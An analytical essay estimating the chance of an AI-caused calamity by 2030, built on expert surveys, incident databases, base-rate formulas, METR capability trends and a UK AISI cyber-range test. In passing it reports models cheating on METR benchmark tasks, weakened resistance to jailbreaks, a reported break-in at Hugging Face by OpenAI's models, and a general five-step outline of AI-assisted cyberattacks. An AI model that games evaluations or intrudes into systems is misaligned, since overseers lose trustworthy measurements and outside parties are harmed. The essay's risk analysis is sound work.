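A play-money market is a poor source of a second opinion here. In March 2025, Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans* gave a 5% chance that AI would kill that many within three months. Only about seven people seem to have traded. One commenter pointed out that in most cases where this happens, AI kills everybody, so Manifold never pays out. Traders who care about winning therefore have little reason to bet on it, which makes the market price weak evidence of what they believe.

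LEAP's median expert also put AI's share of global catastrophic risk at about two-thirds if progress is rapid and about 30% if it is slow. In October 2024, the median forecast in Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) was a 30% chance that a global catastrophe, if one occurred, would be due to an AI failure, with a range of 10% to 66.6%. Forecasters who agree on AI's share may still disagree about the size of the risk. For example, one might give AI two-thirds of a 15% risk and another two-thirds of a 0.15% risk.

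### Damage to democracy

An AI calamity may damage institutions without killing anyone. LEAP's ninth survey included a question on democratic backsliding that can be checked against the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index, which classifies two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian. The median expert and superforecaster expected that number to stay about the same through 2040. Assuming rapid AI progress, however, the median expert saw a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the other eight countries would join them, and a 5% chance that at least three would.

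The deadline is ten years too late for a forecast to 2030, and the institute published no figure for an earlier date. The question is also about a world of rapid progress, but it doesn't require that AI cause the change, so a coup would count even if AI had no part in it. The forecast is useful here as a check on other forecasts of institutional harm, because experts who expect no net change by 2040 on the most likely path would hardly expect democracy to collapse worldwide by 2030.

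The panel also forecast benefits from rapid progress. In the next survey, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, its forecasts included a ten-year jump in life expectancy.

### Twenty-four risks over five years

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their answers. Their 272 participants came from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk on which they claimed expertise, participants divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to September 2030. The points given to the catastrophic level are the percentage probability of a catastrophe. The number of participants rating each risk ranged from 34 for environmental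 harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

Participants estimated the risks under two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue what they are doing but add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. Under business as usual, participants' average estimate of the probability of a catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks.

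| Risk | Business as usual (95% interval) | Pragmatic mitigations | Share of risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% | 43% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% | 39% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% | about 47% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% | 58% |

"Dangerous capabilities" means AI systems have abilities such as deception, hacking or weapons design, whether or not a person misuses them. "Competitive dynamics" means companies or countries race each other and release unsafe systems. "Misalignment" means AI acts against people's goals or values. These categories overlap. An AI that helped someone make a biological weapon could count under both of the top two rows, so adding the rows together could count some catastrophes twice. The study did not estimate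 the chance of at least one catastrophe.

The intervals show how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, but not how far the experts as a group might be from the truth.

MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the research team, argues that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable under most risk-management frameworks. But in the paper, Saeri and colleagues explain that their figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. An engineer who applies a 10% limit to a dam, by contrast, usually has records of other dams to work from. The paper also describes 10% as a convenient reference level. Small changes to the severity scale could move a risk across that level.

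### What the lower figures say about averting harm

The gap between the two scenarios is the closest thing in these forecasts to an estimate of how much harm people can avert. For dangerous capabilities, the mitigations lower the probability of a catastrophe from 21.5% to 12%. Taken literally, this means a catastrophe still happens in 12 of 100 possible histories, and the mitigations prevent one in 9 or 10 of the other 88. If no catastrophe has happened by September 2030, there would be about a one-in-nine chance that the mitigations prevented one. This assumes the mitigations never cause a catastrophe themselves.

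The experts thus expected ordinary, affordable measures to remove close to half of the risk, and more than half of the risk from competitive dynamics. They also expected a large risk to remain. In written comments, some explained that attackers will keep using AI whatever defenders do, and that the companies building AI are also best placed to profit from concentrated power.

This is hard to turn into advice because the experts may have imagined different policy packages, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge. They described pragmatic mitigations in one sentence, to avoid anchoring people on a number such as a share of national income, and did not ask which mitigations would work. One participant might have pictured voluntary tests before release, and another a licensing law with inspectors. If both lowered their forecast from 20% to 12%, their agreement would not show whether voluntary tests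 are enough.

The size of the drop may also have other causes. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may find the biggest risks easier to reduce, that work on those risks may already have started, or that a high probability has more room to fall. Their study can't distinguish between these explanations. Average severity fell by a similar amount for all 24 risks, between 0.36 and 0.53 points on the five-point scale. The risks range from toxic content to power centralisation, so such an even improvement looks more like a general belief that mitigation helps than detailed knowledge of particular safeguards. Asking the same person for forecasts with and without mitigations probably encourages this, because few people would say sensible precautions make no difference.

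Surveys would give better evidence if they asked about specific measures. One could describe a measure in detail, such as mandatory testing by outsiders before release, and randomly assign half of the experts to forecast assuming it is in place and half assuming it is not. The difference between the two groups' forecasts would still reflect opinion, but the experts would all be considering the same measure.

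### Averages, panels and answer formats

Suppose nine experts put the probability of some calamity at 1%, 2%, 3%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 25%, 50% and 80%. The median is 10% and the mean is 21%. The two most worried experts account for 14 of the mean's 21 percentage points. LEAP reports medians and the Delphi study reports means, so two panels with identical answers could produce very different headline figures.

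The mean of a set of forecasts can be higher or lower than the median. Metaculus gives both. For the larger AI malfunction event, the mean was 30.5% and the median 25% in December 2024. For the smaller one, the mean was 64.1% and the median 75% around January 2025. When most people consider an event unlikely, a few high answers pull the mean up, and when most consider it likely, a few low answers pull it down. Calamity forecasts mostly involve unlikely events, so the mean will usually look more alarming than the median.

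Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters, mostly avoids both by using a geometric mean, which gives less weight to high answers than an ordinary average. For a disaster from an accidental release or contamination, three of its members gave 10%, 2% and 0.8%. The group's published aggregate was 2.6%, while the ordinary average is 4.3% and the median is 2%. None of these summaries is the correct answer, and with only three people, the spread from 0.8% to 10% is more informative than any of them.

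The membership of a panel can matter more than the method of averaging. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people who disagreed about AI worked together to find out why. The concerned group, all AI experts, gave a 20% chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. If everybody held their group's view, a panel of twelve concerned members and ten sceptics would have a median of 20%. Replacing two concerned members with sceptics would cut the median to 0.12%, while the mean would only fall from 11% to about 9%. A median limits the effect of a few extreme answers, but it can depend on just a few members when a panel splits into two camps.

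LEAP's median forecasts don't show this kind of disagreement between experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that roughly half of the total variation in the experts' forecasts comes from differences between them, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

The Delphi panel probably leans towards concern. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people directly or through nominations, and 163 of them completed the survey. About 109 other participants came through a public self-nomination form or targeted outreach. The researchers acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risks may worry about them more than their colleagues do, and that participants rated only the risks in their own fields, where their concern may be greatest. In LEAP, however, superforecasters thought the smaller harm event more likely than the experts did, so experts are not always more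 alarmed than superforecasters.

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to a number already seen. After the first round, Delphi participants saw charts of how others had answered, and their forms already contained their own earlier answers. This gives people a chance to correct mistakes, but it can also draw them towards the group, so the third round does not independently confirm the first.

The five-level scale could itself raise the estimates of catastrophe. Somebody with no idea how much harm a risk would cause might spread the 100 points evenly, which puts 20% on catastrophe. A question that asked only for the probability of a million deaths would not suggest that number. One participant who rated discrimination put 70% on "substantial" harm, 30% on "severe" harm and nothing on catastrophe, but the averages suggest that many others were less selective. Even with mitigations, every risk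 kept at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, including exposure to toxic content. If the panel would give 5% to that, perhaps several percentage points of every other figure also come from the answer format.

### Why a million deaths can look more likely than fifty

The Delphi study and LEAP appear to contradict each other. Saeri and colleagues' experts gave a 21.5% chance that dangerous capabilities alone would cause a catastrophe by September 2030, defined as at least a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. LEAP's experts, by the multiplication above, gave about a 15.5% chance of an AI event from any cause with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2031. Any event that meets the Delphi study's threshold also meets LEAP's, and LEAP's question covers more causes and has a slightly later deadline, so its probability should be higher, probably by a lot.

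The figures differ partly because the Delphi estimate of 21.5% assumes no new safeguards, while LEAP's forecasters could allow for whatever they expected governments and companies to do. With pragmatic mitigations, the Delphi estimate is 12%. A forecaster who thought the two scenarios equally likely would estimate 16.75%, almost the same as LEAP's experts. Weighting the scenarios this way removes most of the numerical gap, but it doesn't explain why such different thresholds lead to similar probabilities.

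The definitions differ in the kinds of harm they count as well as in the death toll. LEAP counts only deaths and damage. The Delphi scale covers ten kinds of harm, and a total surveillance state, a global collapse of democracy or a power failure across several countries can each count as a catastrophe, its top level, without a million deaths. Including such outcomes could add a good deal to the estimated probability of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities, which include persuasion and political strategy.

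Harm can also build up gradually in the Delphi study, because participants rated five years of harm from a type of risk, whereas LEAP's question was about an event. One Delphi participant wrote that it would be hard to keep the annual cost of biased AI decisions below $20 billion. The researchers had raised the catastrophic level from $10 billion after a pilot test, because some of the risks already cost more than that every year. But a risk that costs $20 billion a year still counts as a financial catastrophe if participants add up the five years to get $100 billion, even though no single event would make the news.

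The rest of the gap probably comes from the use of means, the five-level scale and a more worried panel. Saeri and colleagues have published their data, so anyone can measure the effect of using means. If the median for dangerous capabilities were 10%, more than half of the 21.5% would come from using the mean. Separating the other two causes would require putting LEAP's exact question to the Delphi panel, or asking LEAP's forecasters to divide 100 points among the five levels.

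Until then, the Delphi figures are more useful for comparing risks and seeing how much experts expect mitigation to help than as probabilities of a single event. For an event with countable deaths or losses, LEAP's implied 13% to 18% is the better starting point, although it comes from multiplying two medians and the panel never gave it directly. The 40% on Metaculus for a larger event is also a reason to allow for a higher probability.

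## Making a first estimate from past harm

The 13% to 18% in LEAP's answers summarises what experts believe. A forecaster can compare it with the historical record by counting how often AI has caused enough harm to meet the threshold. Even if that has never happened, the record is useful, because a longer period without such harm is better evidence of safety. Smaller losses also give some idea of how often to expect larger ones.

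### What the incident databases contain

The AI Incident Database, a public archive built largely from news reports, indexes "harms or near harms" from AI systems in use. Anyone can submit a report, and the editors also look for cases. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) shows that the numbering had reached 1618 by the end of July 2026. Recent entries include a humanoid robot that reportedly kicked a boy in Xinjiang, court filings with invented citations, and the break-in at the software company Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Fewer than one in ten of the titles added between May and July describe a death.

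The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a larger, automated collection. According to OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then label each AI-related event an "incident" if AI led to actual harm, a "hazard" if it plausibly could have led to harm, or unrelated. Harm of any size counts, including injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights and damage to property. In mid-September 2026, the monitor's public page, OECD's *AIM*, showed about 17,629 incidents and hazards.

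RockCyber, a security firm, cites AI Incident Database totals of 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, an increase of 55%. If that growth rate held, the total for 2030 would be about 3,200. These totals are weak evidence about the chance of a calamity, because most incidents are small and the count depends on how hard people look for them.

Atherton, who edits the roundups, is open about this. The database gained 108 incidents in Atherton's winter roundup, 109 in the spring one and 148 between May and July. Fifteen of those 148 concern Kosovo, because Atherton noticed reports of fake election videos there and then searched the local press for earlier cases. Without those 15, the increase from spring would have been 22% instead of 36%, and searches of Balkan news had also raised the spring total. Some incidents are also added late. The summer batch included a wrongful arrest in Maryland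 from June 2021, and Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that the counts for past years keep changing.

The OECD's total has different problems. Warnings count as hazards, so the list includes a speech by China's minister of state security and an interview in which Amodei warned that AI agents could take over the internet. Two entries dated 12 September describe what appears to be the same call by Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to slow AI development. The OECD acknowledges that an article published more than four days after an event is likely to become a separate entry. The total can also fall. A 2025 OECD incident page that displays the same list showed about 17,048 entries when its newest item was dated 16 September, two days later than the newest on the main page.

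Reported incidents have grown in number but not as a share of AI news. *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a conference talk about the OECD monitor, reports that incidents are a stable share of all AI-related events, and the monitor's page reports that their share of AI news has fallen. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the reports into 14 themes and finds that coverage is increasing for some and declining for others. The share can fall while harm grows, because AI news includes product launches and company results, and those stories may multiply faster than harmful events. A count of incidents per hour of AI use would be more informative, but neither database measures use.

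These problems matter much less for large events. Journalists rarely miss an accident that kills 50 people, although they may miss AI's role in it. The databases are therefore more useful for finding events that might count as calamities than for measuring trends.

### Whether a calamity has already happened

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's forecasters about an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, on the assumption that one had not yet happened. That seems right for the money threshold. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists a $25.6 million fraud among the harms AI has helped cause, and $100 billion is about 3,900 times as much. Even the total cybercrime losses the FBI recorded for 2025, whether or not AI was involved, come to about a fifth of the threshold.

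It is less certain whether past harm has met the death threshold. Incident 1492 in the AI Incident Database is a deadly US strike on a primary school in Iran on 28 February 2026, in which a "purportedly AI-enabled" targeting system was "reportedly implicated". Whether it meets LEAP's threshold depends on how many people died and on whether the system selected the school or people chose it using other information. A forecaster who can't establish both facts should count the strike as a possible qualifying event. It almost certainly falls short of the 1,000 deaths in the model question above.

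AI-guided drones in Ukraine are harder to classify. The OECD lists Russia's Geran-4 and Geran-5 drones as a single incident, but they strike many targets on different days. These strikes may well have killed more than 50 people in total. Counting them as one event would mean treating a weapon in regular use as their common cause. Someone would also have to estimate how many of the people killed would have survived if the drones had used older guidance.

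The chatbot cases involve far fewer deaths each. Atherton's summer roundup groups 11 of them, including a suicide in Montreal and a mass shooting at Florida State University that the attacker allegedly planned with ChatGPT's help. To reach 50 deaths, a forecaster would have to add up separate cases and show that the deaths in each would not have happened without the chatbot. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, so even a tiny increase in suicide risk could cause more than 50 deaths a year without anyone being able to identify the victims. Chatbots could also reduce suicides, if they persuade some people to seek help.

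In Incident 1546, Google's earthquake alert system reportedly underestimated the February 2023 Kahramanmaraş earthquake in Turkey and failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people. The earthquake killed more than 50,000, so if a proper warning would have saved one in a thousand of them, at least 50 people died because of the failure. Few people would call this an AI-driven disaster, and the model question excludes it because the death toll would have been far above 1,000 even if the system had worked.

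The record therefore contains no clear case under LEAP's wording and one serious candidate, the school strike. The calculation below starts from zero events, then shows how the estimate changes if the strike counts.

### Estimating the chance of something that has never happened

The traditional tool is Laplace's rule of succession. If an event has happened in *S* out of *N* trials, the rule gives a probability of (*S* + 1)/(*N* + 2) for the next trial. This works for coin tosses, but a period in which a calamity might occur doesn't divide naturally into trials. In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) illustrate the problem with two invented seismologists who have seen no earthquake in ten years and want to estimate the chance of one in the next ten. The first treats the decade as one trial and gets 33%. The second treats it as ten yearly trials and gets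 48%. As the trials become shorter, the answer approaches 50%.

Sevilla and Erdil avoid this by working in continuous time. Suppose events arrive at a constant but unknown yearly rate λ, so that the chance of none in *T* years is e^(−λ*T*). Before looking at the record, the forecaster weights each possible rate in proportion to λ^(*a* − 1), where *a* is a number to be chosen. A record of *n* years without an event multiplies each weight by e^(−λ*n*), which makes high rates less plausible. Averaging the chance of no event over the new weights gives (*n*/(*n* + *T*))^*a*, so the chance of at least one event is

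P = 1 − (*n*/(*n* + *T*))^*a*

The number *a* works like a count of imaginary events added to the record. Without it, the formula would give zero probability to an event that has never happened. Sevilla and Erdil recommend *a* = 1. Another common choice is *a* = 0.5, the Jeffreys prior, which gives the same result whether the forecaster works in events per year or years per event. *Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession* points out that even the usual mathematical definition of a neutral starting assumption depends on this kind of choice.

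From late November 2026 to the end of 2030 is 4.1 years. If the record begins in late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, *n* = 4. If it begins in autumn 2012, when a neural network won an image-recognition contest and set off the current wave of AI, *n* = 14.2. The exponent rises from *a* to *a* + 1 if one event has already occurred.

| Start of record | No event, *a* = 0.5 | No event, *a* = 1 | One event, *a* = 0.5 | One event, *a* = 1 |
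|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 | 30% | 51% | 65% | 76% |
| Autumn 2012 | 12% | 22% | 32% | 40% |

With no events in the record, the estimate ranges from 12% to 51%, depending only on the starting date and imaginary count the forecaster chooses. A forecaster who thinks only AI agents matter, and starts the record in mid-2025, gets 48% or 73%. Sevilla and Erdil warn against using their rule when the record is much shorter than the forecast period, as it would be here.

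The choice matters less when there are more events. Sevilla and Erdil estimated the chance of another large earthquake in Chile within 7.5 years. With the dates of the last three earthquakes, their method gave 62%, while Laplace's rule applied month by month gave 76%. With 14 earthquakes going back to 1906, their method gave 56%, and Laplace's rule applied year by year gave about 60%. AI calamities have no such record.

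The formula also does not account for the size of the event. AI has not killed a tenth of humanity since 2022, so with *a* = 1 the formula gives a 51% chance that it will by the end of 2030. LEAP's median expert gave 1% even with rapid progress. The formula's estimate is too high because it starts from the assumption that very low rates are unlikely, and four years without such an event are too few to correct that.

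Sevilla and Erdil describe a remedy by the researcher Tom Davidson. The forecaster first uses comparable events to estimate how likely the calamity was in the first year of the record. Suppose, for illustration, that this chance was 2%. That is equivalent to adding one imaginary event and 49 quiet years to the record. The chance of the calamity by the end of 2030 is then 7.2% if the record starts in 2022, or 6.1% if it starts in 2012. If the first-year chance was 10%, equivalent to one imaginary event and nine quiet years, the results are 24% and 15%. The starting date now matters much less, but the result depends mostly on the first-year figure. A forecaster who presents any of these results should therefore state the first-year figure and explain why it is better than the alternatives.

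### Extrapolating from smaller losses

A forecaster can also extrapolate from events that were too small to count as major calamities. The forecaster counts losses above some lower level, estimates how quickly they become rarer as they get larger, and extends that pattern up to the threshold for a major calamity. AI has caused too few large losses for this, so the nearest substitute is data on losses from ordinary software.

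Two events stand out, neither caused by AI. Both spread through software updates that customers trusted. In June 2017, a deliberate attack using malware called NotPetya spread from a Ukrainian accounting program to companies around the world and destroyed the data on their computers. The White House put the damage at more than $10 billion. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike mistakenly distributed a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. Parametrix, a cyber-insurance company, estimated that the outage cost the 500 largest US companies, not counting Microsoft, $5.4 billion.

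Suppose, for illustration, that these were the only software events to cost at least $5 billion in the ten years from 2017 through 2026. That is a rate of 0.2 a year. Suppose also that losses follow a power law, in which the rate of events costing at least *x* is

0.2 × (*x*/$5 billion)^(−α)

With α = 1, events ten times as costly are one-tenth as frequent. A smaller α means a heavier tail, with more of the very large events. The chance of at least one event in 4.1 years is then:

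| α | At least $10 billion | At least $100 billion | At least $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 40% | 9.6% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 34% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 1.5 | 25% | 0.9% | 0.03% |

The choice of α makes little difference at $10 billion, which is close to the observed losses. The chances in the top and bottom rows differ by a factor of about ten at $100 billion and almost 70 at $1 trillion. These chances cover any software event, so the forecaster still has to decide what share will involve AI. A quarter is another invented figure, but if AI is essential to that share of events and α is 1, the chance of an AI event is about 10% at $10 billion and 1% at $100 billion.

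Two losses are too few to determine α. The standard estimate divides the number of events by the sum of the natural logarithms of each loss over the minimum. For losses of $5.4 billion and $10 billion, with a minimum of $5 billion, this gives α = 2.6 and a chance of about 0.03% for a $100 billion event. If a third event, costing $100 billion, had also occurred during the decade, the estimate of α would drop to 0.8 and the chance would rise to about 11%, more than 300 times as high. When the tail is heavy, a forecaster who has not yet seen a rare, enormous loss will usually greatly underestimate its probability. If α is 1 or less, the model has no finite average loss, and the average of the recorded losses doesn't settle as the record grows.

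Research on data breaches supports a heavy tail. Maillart and Sornette (2010), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, estimated an exponent of about 0.7 for the number of personal records lost in each breach. The exponent for financial losses could be different, because the cost of a lost record varies. Losses also have an upper limit, since a breach can't expose more people than exist and a cyberattack can't destroy more than the world economy.

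Insurers also have few large losses to learn from, so they often construct scenarios instead. They pick a supplier that many companies depend on, assume how long it stays out of action, and add up the business those companies would lose. In 2023 Lloyd's, the London insurance market, published a scenario in which an attack on a major payments system costs the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years. The scenario shows how a loss could far exceed any on record. But the likelihood of the attack is still a matter of judgment, so the scenario gives forecasters better evidence about size than about probability.

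None of this covers deaths. NotPetya and the CrowdStrike outage interrupted medical care, but published cost estimates can't be converted into a death toll, and an accident that causes little financial damage can kill many people.

### Whether the past is any guide

For most of the period that these estimates use, AI mainly sorted photographs and recommended videos, and agents that work for hours without help did not exist. Ten years without a major calamity under those conditions are weak evidence about the next four. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* makes a similar objection to using the rule for AI development, because the rule assumes that events are independent while technology keeps improving. It also objects that the rule usually overestimates the chance of unprecedented events, since it gives them a 50% chance in the first period. The first error makes the estimate too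 low and the second makes it too high, but we can't assume that they cancel out.

A forecaster who thinks the future will be more dangerous than the past can express the difference as a multiplier. If the coming years are twice as dangerous as the average year in the record, 4.1 years count as 8.2. For the record that begins in 2012, this raises the estimate from between 12% and 22% to between 20% and 37%. If better safeguards make the coming years half as dangerous, the range falls to between 7% and 13%. People who disagree can then investigate whether the multiplier should be two or one-half, instead of arguing about whether AI is "different".

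LEAP's forecasts of ordinary cybercrime give one rough guide to the multiplier. The median expert expected losses reported to the FBI to rise from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $46 billion in 2031 with slow AI progress and $70 billion with rapid progress. Interpolating between the published figures gives average losses for 2027 to 2030 of about 1.7 times the 2025 level in the slow case and 2.5 times in the rapid one. More fraud doesn't necessarily mean more disasters, and the growth would include crimes that don't involve AI. Still, these forecasts make a multiplier of two easier to defend than a multiplier of ten, which would need an explanation of what will change that much.

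About 20% is a reasonable first estimate for LEAP's event (50 deaths or $100 billion) by the end of 2030. It is near the top of the range without a multiplier and at the bottom of the range with a multiplier of two. It is also slightly above LEAP's own implied figure, though the two would no longer be close if the record began in 2022. For the model question's $10 billion event, the software losses suggest a first estimate of about 10%, before adding anything for events that meet the threshold through deaths. Both estimates depend heavily on assumptions, and a forecaster should be willing to change either one substantially after examining how AI could cause such an event and what could prevent it.

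## Assessing each path to a calamity and the safeguards on it

The first estimates, about 20% for LEAP's event and 10% for a $10 billion event, treat AI as a single source of harm. A forecaster can improve on them by separately assessing four paths to a calamity and the safeguards against each: a cyberattack on critical systems, a biological attack, loss of control over AI agents, and the failure of AI that people rely on in infrastructure, finance or war. All four depend on how capable AI becomes and how soon.

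### The pace of progress

The best-known measure of capability is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person. METR gives the same tasks, most of them in software, to people and to models, and fits a curve to each model's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

In this formula, *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* = *h*, the chance of success is 50%. In the version of the measure that METR (2026) released in January, the horizon was 3.5 minutes for an early GPT-4 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes.

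Horizons have grown roughly exponentially, but the doubling time depends on where the trend line begins.

| Trend since | Doubling time | Growth over 4.1 years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | about 200 times |
| 2023 | 131 days | about 2,800 times |
| 2024 | 89 days | about 115,000 times |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of almost 600, so extending the curve to 2030 is close to useless. The curve also depends on which tasks are measured. When METR revised its task set in January, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

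Two outside statisticians have since examined the measure. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%, but that a systematic error could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned the scale because, for AI, tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult than tasks that take 2 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models passed through the easier range between 2023 and early 2025, so part of the fast growth in those years may be a result of the scale.

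By mid-2026 the measure also had too few hard tasks. Only 5 of the 228 take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Cheating made the measure even less reliable. METR's figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours if it counted runs in which the model cheated as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR regards none of the three figures as robust.

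*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on 20 November, reports new measurements on longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), progress is still exponential where a computer can check the answer, but models are weaker where the work takes judgment. METR's staff did not find any of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Even on this kind of work, though, the newest models are "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

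Figures from ordinary work at AI companies are lower than METR's benchmark suggests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October the company's agents went from completing 23% of two-to-four-hour research tasks to 46%, and from 13% to 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* estimates that agents can succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI (after an adjustment for unclear instructions and broken tools) and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolating from the benchmark gives values 33 and 41 times as high. Part of that gap comes from how task length is measured, because METR times generally skilled programmers and a specialist may do the same task up to ten times faster.

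Naam concludes that forecasts of imminent superintelligence are wrong, but the success rate to use when forecasting calamities depends on the path. An attacker can try repeatedly, and five independent attempts with a 46% chance each give a 95% chance of at least one success. The 50% horizon, or an even lower bar, is therefore the better guide to misuse. The operator of a power grid needs the AI to be right nearly every time, so even Naam's 80% figure is too lenient for accidents.

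The remaining uncertainty about pace is over what caused the speed-up at Anthropic. The Indian Express reported that METR is confident faster growth in training compute did not cause it, and that METR saw no significant bottleneck ahead. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess is that Anthropic's own use of AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. But Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it. Outsiders cannot settle this from the evidence Anthropic has allowed METR to publish. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics doubt METR can be a check on a company whose cooperation it needs.

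Anthropic may also have been catching up. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 on an index that Epoch AI, a research group, builds from many benchmarks. Their successors are about level. The speed-up should fade over the next few releases if it came from catching up, and continue if it came from AI doing research.

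Until then, a forecaster can assume that what only the best models can do in December 2026 will be widely available by 2028, which is a weaker assumption than any of these trend lines.

### A cyberattack on critical systems

For an AI-assisted cyberattack to become a calamity, the attackers have to get through five steps.

| Step | Main safeguard |
|---|---|
| Get a capable model to cooperate | Refusals, monitoring of accounts, access for approved customers only |
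| Get into a network | Quick repair of known flaws, fewer systems exposed to the internet |
| Take over the accounts that control the network | Separated networks, strong authentication, automated protection on each machine |
| Go unnoticed for long enough | Security staff watching and responding |
| Cause damage that spreads or lasts | Backups, manual operation, a variety of suppliers |

The strongest new evidence concerns the third step. On 1 December the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published a test of three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the network had no deliberately planted attack route. Security specialists had reviewed the design. The models started on a machine connected to the network, with no login, and had to gain control of the research division's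 Windows systems.

Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) cyber range in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, never solved it. The median successful run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the models forming hypotheses about the defences, designing experiments to test them and building their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. AISI had spent five months on the range and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Since professional testers underestimated these models, other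 forecasters should assume that they could too.

Twelve successes in twelve runs would be unlikely if the true success rate were below about 78%. But that figure applies to only one network, which was easier to attack than AISI intended. A faulty router setting let the models pose as machines already inside the network, so the runs provide little evidence about the second step. Nobody was watching for intruders, so the fourth step was not tested. The range had no cloud services, some Windows protections were off, and the software lacked the latest security updates. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK agency that defends against such attacks, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

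However, AISI regards the results as a minimum, because it didn't try larger budgets, better tools or a human guiding the model. A thousand runs at the median cost come to $168,000, a small sum for a criminal gang that expects a ransom of millions.

AISI switched off the models' own safeguards, so its test doesn't show how well the first step is blocked. The public depends largely on OpenAI for that evidence. The company's safety framework reserves "Critical" in cybersecurity for models that can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets. OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra in that category in September and has since added both GPT-6.2 models. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi reviews the system card, the safety document that OpenAI published with the GPT-6.2 models. OpenAI disclosed there that the models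 had become worse at resisting jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, and that it adjusted the refusals in response. thezvi considers the problem only partly fixed. OpenAI also limits the version with fewer cybersecurity refusals to a small group of approved users.

These controls probably won't last until 2030. AISI thinks open-weight models with comparable skills may appear in 2027, according to Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and train its refusals away. Each network's defenders will then have to protect it themselves. The National Cyber Security Centre advises them to fix flaws within hours, cut unnecessary internet connections and monitor their networks continuously. Large companies can do this, but many hospitals and town councils can't. A hospital, for example, can't switch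 off an old scanner just because its software is insecure.

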